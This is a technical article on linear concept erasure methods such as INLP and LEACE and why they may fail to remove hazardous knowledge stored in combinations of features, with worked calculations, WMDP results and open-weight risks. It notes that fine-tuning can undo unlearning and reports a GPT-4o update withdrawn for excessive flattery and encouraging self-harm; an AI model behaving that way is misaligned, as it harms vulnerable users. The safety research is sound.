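# Limits of linear concept erasure for hazardous knowledge stored in combinations of features

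## Features, erasure and hazardous knowledge

Linear concept erasure is a family of techniques that edit the numbers inside a neural network so that no linear classifier can detect a chosen concept in them. Researchers have applied it to concepts such as gender, which a developer might not want a network to use. It could also be useful for safety, because a language model trained on much of the public web picks up some knowledge that would help a person make a weapon or break into a computer network. Whether linear erasure can remove this hazardous knowledge and leave the rest intact depends on how the network stores that knowledge. The techniques work best on a concept that lies along one line in the network's internal space. Knowledge that appears only when several harmless concepts occur together is harder to erase, and some hazardous knowledge may well be of that kind.

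### Activations, directions and probes

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, the network holds a list of numbers, often several thousand, for each token (a word or a piece of one). This list is called the activation, and the next layer takes it as input. The model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how each layer turns one activation into the next. Unlike activations, which change with every input, the weights stay the same until someone trains the model again.

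A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, for instance that a text is in French or that the last word was a surname. Much research on the insides of networks assumes that features correspond to directions, lines in activation space along which the feature varies. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write the activation for two features as the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the features' strengths and W₁ and W₂ are their directions. They also give a reason to expect networks to represent features linearly. A typical layer applies a linear function and then a nonlinearity, such as setting negative numbers to zero, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly represented feature in a single step, while a feature in another format would take more. The linear account is a well-supported hypothesis but not a law, and the experiments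 in their paper use small networks and synthetic data.

Elhage and colleagues show that a network can represent more features than its activations have dimensions if the feature directions are only almost perpendicular. The features then interfere with each other somewhat, so erasing one direction also removes part of its neighbours. According to a formula in *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), plain removal of one direction leaves a share 1 − ρ² of the squared length of another, where ρ is the cosine between them. The neighbour therefore loses 9 per cent of its squared length at a cosine of 0.3 and 81 per cent at 0.9.

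To find out whether an activation carries a concept, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight of its own, adds up the products and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose that activations had only two numbers, and that the concept was whether a sentence is about medicine:

| Sentence | Activation | First number minus second | After deleting the direction |
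|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, A | (4, 2) | 2 | (3, 3) |
| Medical, B | (2, 0) | 2 | (1, 1) |
| Other, C | (2, 4) | −2 | (3, 3) |
| Other, D | (0, 2) | −2 | (1, 1) |

Neither number alone separates the two groups, because the value 2 appears in both groups in both positions. A probe with weights 1 and −1 and a threshold of zero classifies all four sentences correctly. It uses the direction (1, −1), which a projection deletes by subtracting from each activation its component along (1, −1). The last column shows the result. The medical sentences are now at (3, 3) and (1, 1), and so are the others, so no classifier of any kind can tell the two groups apart.

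Linear erasure aims for linear guardedness, which means that no linear probe can predict the concept better than a constant guess. A nonlinear probe may still succeed, because it can multiply features together or draw a curved boundary. The two best-known methods, INLP (iterative nullspace projection) and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), both target linearly decodable information, according to the survey of earlier work in *MANCE* (2026), a paper on making such edits more precise.

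### What "removing knowledge" can mean

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. Success could mean that nobody can read the concept from the activations, that the model no longer produces the answer, or that the weights no longer hold the information. A model can easily meet one of these criteria without meeting all three.

A model can stop producing an answer while its activations still contain the relevant knowledge. The final layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that depend only on the differences between them. If moving the activation along some direction raises every score by the same amount, the probabilities do not change. A concept that varies only along this direction therefore has no effect on the text the model produces, but anyone who inspects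 the activation can still find it in full. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) uses this observation to formally separate output suppression from erasure.

Reisizadeh and colleagues also give a harmless example from a benchmark of news articles. When asked what year a television presenter had hosted a certain party, a model that had undergone an unlearning method called NPO answered 2004 instead of the correct 2005. A small decoder that they had trained to generate text from the activations at layer 28, three layers before the last, still produced 2005. They evaluated such decoders on questions outside the decoders' training set, so the decoders are unlikely to have simply memorised the answers.

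A claim about activations needs to specify the layer and the kind of probe. If a linear probe does no better than guessing at layer 10, the fact can't be read linearly at that layer. A nonlinear probe might still recover it there, and layer 15 might retrieve it from its own weights.

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) gives an exact definition of removing a fact from a model's weights. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Had it been founded in 1949, the training text would have been different, and training would have produced slightly different weights. If unlearning has truly removed the fact, the resulting weights should not differ predictably between the two cases. Formally, the condition is I(U(θ), Y) = 0, where Y is the answer, θ is the trained weights, U is the unlearning procedure, and I is mutual information,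 the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The definition covers only facts that nobody could work out from general knowledge. Probes cannot establish that the condition holds, because a linear probe may fail on a model that still gives the answer to a cleverly worded prompt. Deeb and Roger therefore test for relearning by briefly training the unlearned model further. For facts from the original training run, this restored most of the lost accuracy under every unlearning method they tried.

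Absence from the weights is the strongest of these conditions. If the weights carry no information about the answer, neither does anything the model computes from them, unless the prompt supplies it. But absence from what the model computes does not imply absence from the weights. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) arranges similar notions into levels and matches them to adversaries. Behavioural suppression holds, under standard conditions, against people who can only send prompts. True forgetting would hold even against people with full access to the model, but the survey describes it as an open problem for large language models.

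Linear erasure directly changes only a model's activations, and it removes only the information that a linear probe could read at the edited layer. The model's answers may change because later layers lose information they had used, but the method guarantees nothing about those answers. An eraser that runs as an extra step between two layers leaves the model's weights unchanged.

### Hazardous knowledge and the WMDP benchmark

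A thorough public test of hazardous knowledge would itself reveal that knowledge, so *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses a proxy. The benchmark, whose name is short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. They deal with precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge, and the team removed whatever its domain experts flagged as sensitive. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

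The model gets each question without worked examples, and its answer is whichever of the letters A to D it gives the highest score. Guessing yields 25 per cent, so results should be compared with 25 rather than zero. Before any unlearning, Zephyr-7B, a small open model of the time, scored 63.7 per cent in biology and 44.0 per cent in cybersecurity. A model would get the same scores if it could correctly answer about half of the biology questions and a quarter of the cybersecurity questions, and guessed at the rest.

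Li and colleagues also tested Zephyr-7B on 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Its accuracy was similar on the private and public questions, both before and after unlearning. This suggests that the public questions are a reasonable proxy for the private ones, at least in biology. It does not test whether multiple-choice questions measure what a person could do with the model's help.

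The same paper introduced RMU, or representation misdirection for unlearning. RMU retrains the weights of a few layers to push activations on hazardous text towards a fixed random direction and make them much larger, so that later layers can extract little useful information from them. A second term in the training objective keeps activations on ordinary text close to those of the original model.

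### Conjunctive knowledge

A model with a high WMDP score is not necessarily dangerous. As Li and colleagues point out, it may lack the reasoning ability to put the pieces of knowledge together in the right sequence. Single facts are also combinations, on a much smaller scale.

Conjunctive knowledge is knowledge that a model expresses only when several features, called its ingredients, are present together. One example is the fact that Michael Jordan played basketball, since neither the first name nor the surname is enough on its own to determine a person's sport. Let a be 1 when the first name is Michael and 0 otherwise, and let b be 1 when the surname is Jordan and 0 otherwise. The model should express the fact only when both are 1. Adding separate contributions from a and b cannot produce this result, because each must contribute nothing on its own, so their sum is zero even when both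 names are present. The model needs the product ab, which is 1 only when both names are present. This product is an example of a feature interaction, which is a dependence on features together that is not the sum of their separate effects.

3Blue1Brown's *Neural Networks*, a series of lessons for a general audience, pictures the ingredients as one direction for the first name Michael and another, nearly perpendicular, for the surname. Something similar happens in at least one real model. Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied how Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, recalls the sports of 1,500 athletes in baseball, basketball and American football. For athletes whose names consist of two tokens, the first two layers do little more than add a vector for the first name to a vector for the surname. A linear probe identifies the sport poorly at that stage, but with about 90 per cent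 accuracy by layer 6. The same fact is therefore represented as a pair of ingredients in the early layers and as something close to a single direction a few layers later.

An eraser could project out the direction for the sport after the lookup, but before the lookup the activations mostly represent just the names.

### Open weights

How thoroughly knowledge must be removed depends on who holds the model. A company that serves a model through its own interface can filter requests, watch for abuse and apply unlearning as the last step before deployment. Because its users can't access the weights, suppressing answers may be enough if they stay suppressed under hostile prompting. Li and colleagues mainly had this setting in mind, and they leave relearning in open models to future work.

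An open-weight model is one whose weights anybody can download. People who have the weights can inspect the activations at every layer, switch off any step and retrain the whole model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this lets them train the model further for harmful purposes, delete protective code and reverse earlier safety training. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) finds that people with the skill to fine-tune a model can often undo edits to how it represents harmful concepts, a category that includes concept erasure.

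A developer also cannot correct a mistake after releasing a model's weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare two OpenAI releases in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. OpenAI withdrew an update of its hosted model GPT-4o in April 2025 after outside evaluators found it excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. It could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, and that the realistic aim is to make this laborious.

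Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) add a qualification in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Running and retraining the largest open models takes considerable computing power and expertise, so at the frontier the danger comes mainly from well-resourced actors. But once one of them has made and shared an altered copy, others can use it without repeating the work.

WMDP argues that because a cyberweapon needs several components, removing knowledge of the components reduces the hazard, so its questions cover components that are primarily offensive. This works as long as at least one component has little legitimate use. WMDP's own results suggest what is lost otherwise, since RMU sharply lowered accuracy on introductory virology and computer security, subjects that students and defenders need. In the harmless example, deleting the direction for Michael would stop the model from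 recalling the basketball player Michael Jordan, but also the actor Michael Caine. Deleting the direction for Jordan would also stop it from recalling the politician Barbara Jordan. If both directions stay, later layers can still look up the pair. It is therefore unclear what a projection can remove when the hazard lies in the combination and the components are legitimate knowledge.

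## How linear erasure works and what it guarantees

How a projection can affect a combination of features depends on what it guarantees about a single concept. INLP and LEACE both use a set of labeled activations to compute a fixed map, which the developer then applies to every activation at the chosen layer. The two methods differ greatly in how much other information they destroy.

### Iterative nullspace projection

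*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced INLP to stop classifiers from relying on attributes such as gender or race. INLP begins by training a linear classifier to predict the concept. For a concept with two values, the classifier has one weight vector w, and its prediction depends on an activation x only through the product w·x. Its nullspace is the set of activations for which this product is zero. If w has length one, projecting x onto the nullspace gives x − (w·x)w. The product is then zero for every activation, so this particular classifier makes the same prediction for all of them.

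A new classifier trained on the projected activations often still predicts the concept better than guessing, because several directions can each correlate partly with the concept. INLP projects out the new classifier's direction too, and repeats until a new classifier does no better than always predicting the most common label. In practice, Ravfogel and colleagues fixed the number of rounds beforehand, at 35 for word vectors and 300 for BERT, an early language model.

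The word vectors came from GloVe, which assigns one fixed vector to each word, and the labels marked words as leaning male or female. A linear classifier separated the two groups perfectly before the edit and with 49.3 per cent accuracy after it. Learning the directions from data worked better than picking them by hand. Ten rounds of INLP brought accuracy down to 54.4 per cent, while deleting ten hand-picked directions, such as "he" minus "she", brought it down only to 80.7 per cent. But a small neural network trained on the vectors after all 35 rounds still recovered gender with 85.0 per cent accuracy. Another nonlinear classifier, a support vector machine with a radial kernel, did no better than chance on the same vectors, so the failure of one nonlinear classifier is weak evidence that others will fail.

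Each round on a two-valued concept removes one dimension. Projecting out w changes the distance between two activations by at most the difference between their components along w, so two words that lean equally male stay the same distance apart. The losses can still add up over hundreds of rounds. On a set of 393,423 short biographies, INLP lowered the accuracy of a BERT-based classifier of professions from 80.9 to 75.2 per cent.

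Erasing a concept reduces accuracy more when the concept correlates with the task. One experiment used INLP to erase the writer's dialect in a task of classifying tweets as happy or sad. Accuracy fell only from 76 to 75 per cent when both dialects were equally common among happy and sad tweets. When one dialect made up 80 per cent of the happy tweets and 20 per cent of the sad ones, it fell from 84 to 67 per cent.

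### Why INLP removes too much

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) shows the waste with a four-point example in which each activation has two numbers, x₁ and x₂. To make the numbers concrete, let x₁ be 1 for formal text and −1 for informal text, and let the label z be 1 for questions and −1 for statements. The second number is x₂ = x₁ + z, and the aim is to erase z.

| Text | Original | INLP, round 1 | INLP, round 2 | Difference of means removed | LEACE |
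|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal question | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Formal statement | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Informal question | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Informal statement | (−1, −2) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Average squared change | | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The best linear classifier computes x₂ − x₁, which equals z, so INLP first deletes the direction (−1, 1). The points now lie on a diagonal line, but the questions are still higher along it on average, and a threshold at 1 classifies three of the four points correctly. INLP then deletes the diagonal direction too, which removes all the remaining information, including the information about formality.

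The average question is at (0, 1) and the average statement is at (0, −1), so they differ only in the second number. Deleting that number alone would have been enough to erase z, and it would have kept formality.

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) prove in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* that, for linear regression, the direction to delete is the covariance between activations and label. This usually differs from the direction of the best predictor, which INLP deletes first. They found no formula for classification, so they proposed R-LACE, which trains a classifier to predict the concept while adjusting a projection to make the prediction as bad as possible. The projection may remove only a fixed number of dimensions. Searching directly over projections is hard, so R-LACE searches a larger, smoother set of matrices that contains them.

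In experiments on frozen BERT activations, R-LACE removed a single direction and lowered the accuracy of gender prediction from 99.32 to 52.48 per cent, slightly below the 53.52 per cent achieved by always guessing the same gender. Profession accuracy barely moved, from 79.14 to 78.86 per cent. INLP left gender accuracy at 98.98 per cent after removing one direction. It needed about 100 directions to achieve a similar reduction, and by then profession accuracy had fallen to 71.94 per cent.

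### Equal class means

Belrose and colleagues prove that activations are linearly guarded for a concept exactly when every class has the same mean activation. Equivalently, every component of the activation has zero covariance with the label. For labels 0 and 1, the equivalence follows from Cov(x, z) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀), where x is the activation, z is the label, p is the share of examples with label 1, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the class means.

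If all classes have the same mean, a linear probe can do no better than a constant guess under the usual training losses. The probe's average output over a class equals its output at the class mean. Because the usual losses are convex, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at that average output. Replacing every example with its class mean therefore never raises the probe's loss, and when the means are equal, it gives every example the same output.

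Conversely, if the covariance between x and z is not zero, some linear probe beats the best constant guess. That guess is a probe whose weights are all zero. Under cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, the slope of the loss with respect to the weights at that point is −Cov(x, z). Because this slope is not zero, some small change to the weights lowers the loss.

"Better than a constant guess" here refers to convex losses, and a linear classifier that does no better on these can still be more accurate. Suppose activations are single numbers and the two classes are equally common. One class always has the value 0, and the other has −1 three times out of four and 3 otherwise. Both means are 0, yet a threshold at −0.5 classifies 87.5 per cent of the examples correctly. A probe trained with cross-entropy would not find this threshold, since its optimal weight is zero, but a linear classifier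 tuned for accuracy could.

### The smallest edit

The theorem reduces erasure to a problem with an exact solution. An affine map r(x) = Ax + b multiplies the activation by a matrix and adds a constant vector. If Σxz is the covariance between the original activations and the labels, the covariance after the map is AΣxz. By the theorem, the map achieves linear guardedness exactly when AΣxz = 0. Many matrices satisfy this condition, including the zero matrix, which removes all information from the activations. LEACE is the map that satisfies it with the smallest average squared change to the activations.

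The derivation goes through whitening, a change of coordinates after which all coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance one. The matrix W that does this is the inverse square root of the activations' own covariance matrix (a pseudoinverse, if some directions never vary). Rotate the whitened coordinates so that the first few span the directions that covary with the label and the others have no covariance with it. Every number in the original activation is a weighted sum of these coordinates, and so is every number in the edited one. Because the coordinates are uncorrelated and have variance one, the average squared change to a number is the sum of the squared differences between its old and new weights. Guardedness forces the weights on the first few coordinates to zero. All the other weights are free, and the cheapest choice is to leave them alone. In the original coordinates, this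 gives

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[x]),

where E[x] is the mean activation, W⁺ undoes the whitening, and P is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of WΣxz, the whitened covariance with the label. The formula centres the activation, whitens it, keeps only the part that covaries with the label, undoes the whitening and subtracts the result from x. It requires only means and covariances, which a program can accumulate while it runs through the data, and no iterative training.

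For a two-valued concept, the formula simplifies to r(x) = x − δ · [v·(x − E[x])] / (v·δ), where δ is the difference between the class means, Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations (assumed invertible), and v = Σ⁻¹δ is the direction a least-squares classifier would use. LEACE measures the concept along v and subtracts it along δ. In the four-point example, it measures x₂ − x₁ and subtracts this from the second number, which turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₁, x₁).

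A projection that measures along one direction and subtracts along another is called oblique. Earlier methods used orthogonal projections because these move a point to the nearest place on a given plane. But guardedness determines only which directions must go to zero, not which plane the points end up on. In the example, x₁ carries some information about x₂ and none about z, so LEACE can use x₁ to fill in part of what it deletes. This halves the average squared change, from 2 to 1. The two kinds of projection coincide only in special cases, such as when the activations vary equally in all directions.

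An oblique projection can also lengthen activations, as when the informal question moves from (−1, 0) to (−1, −1). At certain layers of some language models, Belrose and colleagues saw activations grow until the model's output was no longer a valid number. They fixed this by mixing in enough of an orthogonal projection to keep the total variance from increasing.

The same mathematics covers a simpler technique that is popular for steering language models. A developer averages the activations on text with and without some behaviour, scales the difference between the averages to a unit vector s, and replaces each activation h with h − (h·s)s. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) prove in *MidSteer* that this is LEACE if the activations have mean zero and the identity matrix as their covariance. Whitening then does nothing, and P is the projection onto s. Real activations seldom meet these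 conditions. When they don't, removing the difference of means still makes the class means equal, and so still achieves linear guardedness, but it generally disturbs the activations more than necessary.

### Erasure inside language models

On BERT activations of the biographies, LEACE reduced linear prediction of gender to chance with a small edit, and ran about a hundred times faster than R-LACE. The existing profession classifier's accuracy fell from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent, and the gap between how often it recognised men's and women's professions shrank from 0.198 to 0.084. When Belrose and colleagues retrained the classifier on the erased activations, accuracy rose to 78.1 per cent, but the gap widened to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the reduction. LEACE makes the mean activations for men and women equal over the whole dataset, but not necessarily within each profession, where this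 gap arises.

They also erased part of speech, with 18 categories such as noun and verb, from single layers of BERT. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a linear classifier could still predict part of speech better than by guessing. The two methods also gave different results about where BERT uses part of speech. LEACE had little effect on word prediction before layer 8 and the largest effect at layer 11, whereas INLP's effect peaked at layer 6. INLP's effect is hard to attribute to part of speech because it removed so many dimensions.

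Concept scrubbing applies LEACE at every layer, fitting each eraser to the activations produced after the earlier layers have been scrubbed. Erasers fitted separately on the unedited model might fail when combined, because each edit changes the activations that reach later layers. Belrose and colleagues scrubbed part of speech from seven open models and measured their loss on text prediction in bits per byte, where lower is better. The table shows four of these models. SAL is an orthogonal-projection method that erases the same linear information, and the random control removes the same number of randomly chosen dimensions.

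| | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 30B | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Random control | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| LEACE | 1.73 | 1.96 | 2.25 | 3.20 |
| SAL | 3.24 | 3.16 | 3.44 | 4.69 |
| Token frequencies alone | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

The random control had little effect, so the models do depend on the linear information about part of speech. After LEACE, Pythia 12B predicted text worse than a table of token frequencies would. SAL did far more harm for the same guardedness, so much of its effect was collateral damage, and some of LEACE's may be too. Part of speech is also among the broadest concepts in language. Belrose and colleagues call for tests on much narrower concepts, with checks of the model's behaviour. Hazardous knowledge would be such a case, and their results provide little evidence about how cleanly scrubbing would remove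 it.

### Damage to overlapping features

Erasing one direction also shortens any retained direction that overlaps with it, as the formula from *Hidden not Deleted* shows. If u is the erased direction and v a retained one, both unit vectors with cosine ρ between them, an orthogonal projection turns v into v − ρu, which has length √(1 − ρ²). The response of a later layer whose weights still point along v shrinks further, because v·(v − ρu) = 1 − ρ². At a cosine of 0.9, v keeps 44 per cent of its length, but the layer's response falls to 19 per cent. A retrained layer could scale the feature up again, but would also amplify any noise.

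If an orthogonal projection removes several perpendicular directions, the fraction of v's squared length that it removes is the sum of their squared cosines with v. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so a randomly chosen direction loses on average 2 per cent of its squared length to a projection that removes 17 dimensions, and 47 per cent to one that removes 360.

Cai, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, prove that no choice of fixed linear map avoids this kind of cost. They study classifiers of objects, faces and speakers from which a developer wants to delete several classes. Deletion in their theorem means that no linear probe on the edited activations can tell the forgotten classes apart from one another. The cost is the average squared change in the scores of the retained classes, summed over those classes, on inputs that belong to them. Its minimum is

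Σ cos²θᵢ · eᵢ.

The angles θᵢ are the principal angles between two subspaces. The first is spanned by the differences between the forgotten classes' means, and the second by the directions that the output layer uses for the retained classes. Each eᵢ measures how strongly the output layer uses the corresponding direction. If both subspaces are one-dimensional, cos²θ equals ρ². The minimum is zero only if the subspaces are perpendicular, and in all five benchmarks the first lay almost entirely inside the second. The proof assumes that each class follows a normal distribution with the same covariance. The formula above also assumes that the retained activations are equally large in every direction, though there is a version that doesn't require this.

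The bound does not apply to an edit that depends on the input. Cai and colleagues' method uses the classifier's own scores to judge whether an input belongs to a forgotten class, and deletes the subspace mainly when it does. If that judgement were always right, the edit would not harm retained inputs, but an error either disturbs a retained input or leaves a forgotten one recognisable. The check is an extra step in the network, so it offers little protection in an open-weight model, where anyone can remove it.

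Some of the overlap between concepts may be avoidable. In *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, Pont and Garth (2026) measure interference between two concepts as the relative drop in how well a probe recovers one after LEACE has erased the other. They then train a transformation of the activations that reduces this interference, and apply it before erasure. Accuracy on the worst-performing group of examples rose by 21.89 points on average, while about as much of the erased concept remained recoverable as without the transformation. In a language model, though, the later layers were trained on the original activations and might need retraining to use the transformed ones.

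### What the guarantee leaves out

LEACE equalises the means of the groups the labels define. If the labels mark texts about virology, the guarantee covers the topic, not any particular fact within it. The guarantee also does not extend to subgroups. Ravfogel and colleagues point out in their INLP paper that a dataset of biographies can be guarded for gender as a whole while gender remains predictable among the nurses. They addressed this by training each round's classifier on a single, randomly chosen profession, which requires knowing in advance which subgroups matter.

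The means are also computed from the developer's data, so they match only approximately on new text from the same source and may not match at all on other kinds of text. This is a minor problem when erasing gender from biographies, but it matters more for hazardous knowledge, because someone trying to extract that knowledge can choose unusual prompts.

The guarantee also covers only linear classifiers at the edited layer, and the later layers of a network are nonlinear. The neural network that recovered gender from INLP's output with 85.0 per cent accuracy had a single hidden layer. In the R-LACE experiments on word vectors, nonlinear classifiers still exceeded 90 per cent accuracy. Belrose and colleagues argue that linear erasure may still be enough in practice because interpretability research finds that networks encode many features linearly. They concede that a network trained under such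 erasure might learn to store the concept nonlinearly.

Even models that look linear can recover an erased concept. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) analyses a new classifier, such as one that predicts professions, trained on erased activations. If the classifier chooses between two classes, the paper bounds how much its predictions can reveal about the concept. For example, if the concept has two equally common values and no linear probe predicts it with more than 52 per cent accuracy, the rate at which the classifier chooses either class can differ by at most 4 percentage points between the two groups defined by those values.

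With more classes, the protection can fail completely. Suppose the examples with the concept are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and those without it are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups have mean (0, 0), so the concept is linearly guarded. A four-class classifier whose weight vectors point at the four corners computes each score as a linear function of the activation, but choosing the highest score is a nonlinear step, and the choice identifies the corner. A second linear classifier that receives only this choice can recover the concept perfectly.

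Erased information also leaked from real activations. After R-LACE had erased gender from BERT's activations of the biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues trained classifiers to leak as much as possible, and four to eight classes were enough to recover nearly all the information about gender. Ordinary classifiers choosing between two professions leaked much less. Still, earlier work had assumed that a language model's output layer could not recover an erased concept because the layer is linear, but that layer chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. In the four-corner example, the two numbers together determine the concept even though neither reveals anything about it alone.

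## What linear erasure leaves of a concept that combines two features

The four-corner example is one kind of concept that depends on two features together. How much of such a concept survives linear erasure depends on how the features combine and on whether the network has already computed the combination. The three cases below are calculations with the LEACE formula, not experiments. Each starts from two independent features, a and b, which are equally likely to be +1 (present) or −1 (absent).

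The information that survives can be measured in bits. A label with two equally common values carries 1 bit, and a label that is true a quarter of the time carries −¼ log₂ ¼ − ¾ log₂ ¾ = 0.81 bits. The information left after an edit is the label's bits minus the average uncertainty about the label that remains for a reader who can compute anything from the edited activation. The table gives the position of each input after LEACE. In the last column, c is an extra number that is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise.

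| Features present | XOR label, activation (a, b) | AND label, activation (a, b) | AND label, activation (a, b, c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 1/4) |
| Only a | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (4/3, −2/3, 1/4) |
| Only b | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | (−2/3, 4/3, 1/4) |
| Neither | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (−2/3, −2/3, 1/4) |
| Bits about the label before LEACE | 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Bits about the label after LEACE | 1 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
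| Best accuracy in reading a alone | 100% | 75% | 100% |

### XOR gives a linear eraser nothing to remove

In the four-corner example, the label is the product ab, which is +1 when the features match and −1 when they differ. This is XOR ("exclusive or") with its two class names swapped. Both class means are (0, 0), so LEACE leaves every activation unchanged, and multiplying the two numbers still recovers the label every time.

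A network might also compute the product and give it its own direction, as language models seem to do for many pairs of features. The activation is then (a, b, ab). LEACE deletes the third number, because only it covaries with the label, and leaves (a, b), which still contains the full bit of information about the label.

The class means coincide here only because each feature is present half the time. If each is present with some other probability, both features correlate with their product, and LEACE removes the component of the activation along (1, 1). Inputs with both features then land on the same point as inputs with neither, so neither a nor b is fully readable any more. But inputs with exactly one feature still land elsewhere, so whether the features match remains readable with certainty.

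### AND is partly linear

Now let the label be true only when both features are present. A linear probe can read this label perfectly before any edit, by checking whether a + b is greater than 1. No linear probe can do that for XOR. The difference shows when AND is written out as a sum:

AND = (1 + a)(1 + b)/4 = 1/4 + a/4 + b/4 + ab/4.

The terms a/4 and b/4 are the separate effects of the two features, and ab/4 is their interaction. The three terms are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so a linear reader can account for two thirds of the label's variance. XOR has only the interaction term.

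The class means are (1, 1) for true and (−1/3, −1/3) for false, so their difference lies along (1, 1). Because a and b have equal variance and are uncorrelated, LEACE is an orthogonal projection here, and it maps (a, b) to ((a − b)/2, (b − a)/2). Inputs with both features or neither move to (0, 0), and inputs with exactly one feature do not move.

If an edited activation is at (1, −1) or (−1, 1), the label is false. At (0, 0) the label is true half the time, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. Half of all inputs end up there, so the average uncertainty is 0.5 bits. The label's entropy is 0.81 bits, so the edited activations still carry 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 bits about it, the same amount that the product ab gives about AND. LEACE has removed the linear part of the label but left the interaction intact, because an edited activation is at (0, 0) exactly when the two features match.

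A test that measured only accuracy would miss this residue, because the best guess from the edited activation is right 75 per cent of the time, the same as always guessing "false". But the edited activation still changes the reader's estimate of the probability that both features are present, from 25 per cent to either 50 or 0.

LEACE partly succeeded, but it did so by removing some of the information about the two features that make up the concept. Someone checking only for a can tell whether it is present at (1, −1) and (−1, 1) but has to guess at (0, 0), so accuracy falls from 100 to 75 per cent.

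A developer might ask for a linear eraser that spares both features. SPLINCE, as Pont and Garth describe it, keeps LEACE's condition and also requires the activations to keep their covariance with a chosen task label. Here, no linear map can erase AND while meeting this requirement for both a and b. The activation's covariance with a is (1, 0), its covariance with b is (0, 1), and its covariance with AND is a quarter of their sum. A linear map that preserves the first two therefore also preserves the third, which must be zero for AND to be erased.

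### AND with a coordinate of its own

The network may already have computed the conjunction, which takes only one neuron. A neuron that adds a and b and sets negative sums to zero will output 2 when both features are present and 0 otherwise. Let c be half that output, so that c equals the label, and let the activation be (a, b, c).

The difference between the class means is now δ = (4/3, 4/3, 1). The least-squares direction, along which LEACE measures the concept, is (0, 0, 1), because c alone predicts the label perfectly. The eraser becomes

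r(x) = x − (4/3, 4/3, 1) · (c − 1/4).

Linear erasure moves the activation for the input with both features from (1, 1, 1) to (0, 0, 1/4) and shifts each of the others by (1/3, 1/3, 1/4). The third coordinate is then the same for every input. In the first two coordinates, the three false points average to (0, 0), where the true point also is. The class means therefore coincide, so no linear probe trained in the usual way can beat a constant guess.

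But in the first two coordinates, the true point is at the origin and the false points are at distances of 0.94 or 1.49 from it, so a threshold on distance from the origin recovers the label perfectly. The edit has destroyed no information, because the four inputs still occupy four different points.

A linear classifier can also still detect each feature. The first number is −2/3 when a is absent and 0 or 4/3 when it is present, so a threshold of −1/3 detects a. The same threshold on the second number detects b. The conjunction holds exactly when both numbers exceed −1/3.

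Here the conjunction's own coordinate, c, lets LEACE equalise the class means without merging any inputs, so the extra coordinate does not make the conjunction easier to erase. Deleting only c would achieve even less, because a linear probe could still recover the label from a + b.

### Keeping the ingredients keeps the combination

The last case is an instance of a general argument. A conjunction is a function of its ingredients, so if one reader can recover a from the edited activation and another can recover b, running both and checking that both answers are +1 recovers the conjunction. The same argument applies whether the eraser is linear, nonlinear or random, and it extends to XOR, "a but not b", and functions of ten ingredients.

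The extra step of combining the two features also takes almost no computation. The *LEACE* paper points out that an activation can contain information that is infeasible to extract, as an encrypted message does, but this does not protect a conjunction whose component features are easy to read.

The combined reader's error rate is at most the sum of the two readers' error rates. Two readers that are each 95 per cent accurate therefore give the correct value of the conjunction on at least 90 per cent of inputs. This is useful only if it beats a constant guess. When the conjunction is true for 1 input in 100, always answering "false" is right 99 per cent of the time, and readers with 95 per cent accuracy might fail on exactly the inputs where it is true. The argument therefore works only if both features are readable on the inputs that contain both.

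When the AND label has no coordinate of its own, the result depends heavily on how rare the two features are. If each feature is present in 10 per cent of inputs, LEACE leaves only about 0.003 of the label's 0.081 bits, and reading a alone still succeeds 99 per cent of the time. The edit again merges inputs that have both features with inputs that have neither. Because 81 per cent of inputs have neither feature, the 1 per cent with both are hard to distinguish from them, and the merging does little damage on average to information about the individual features.

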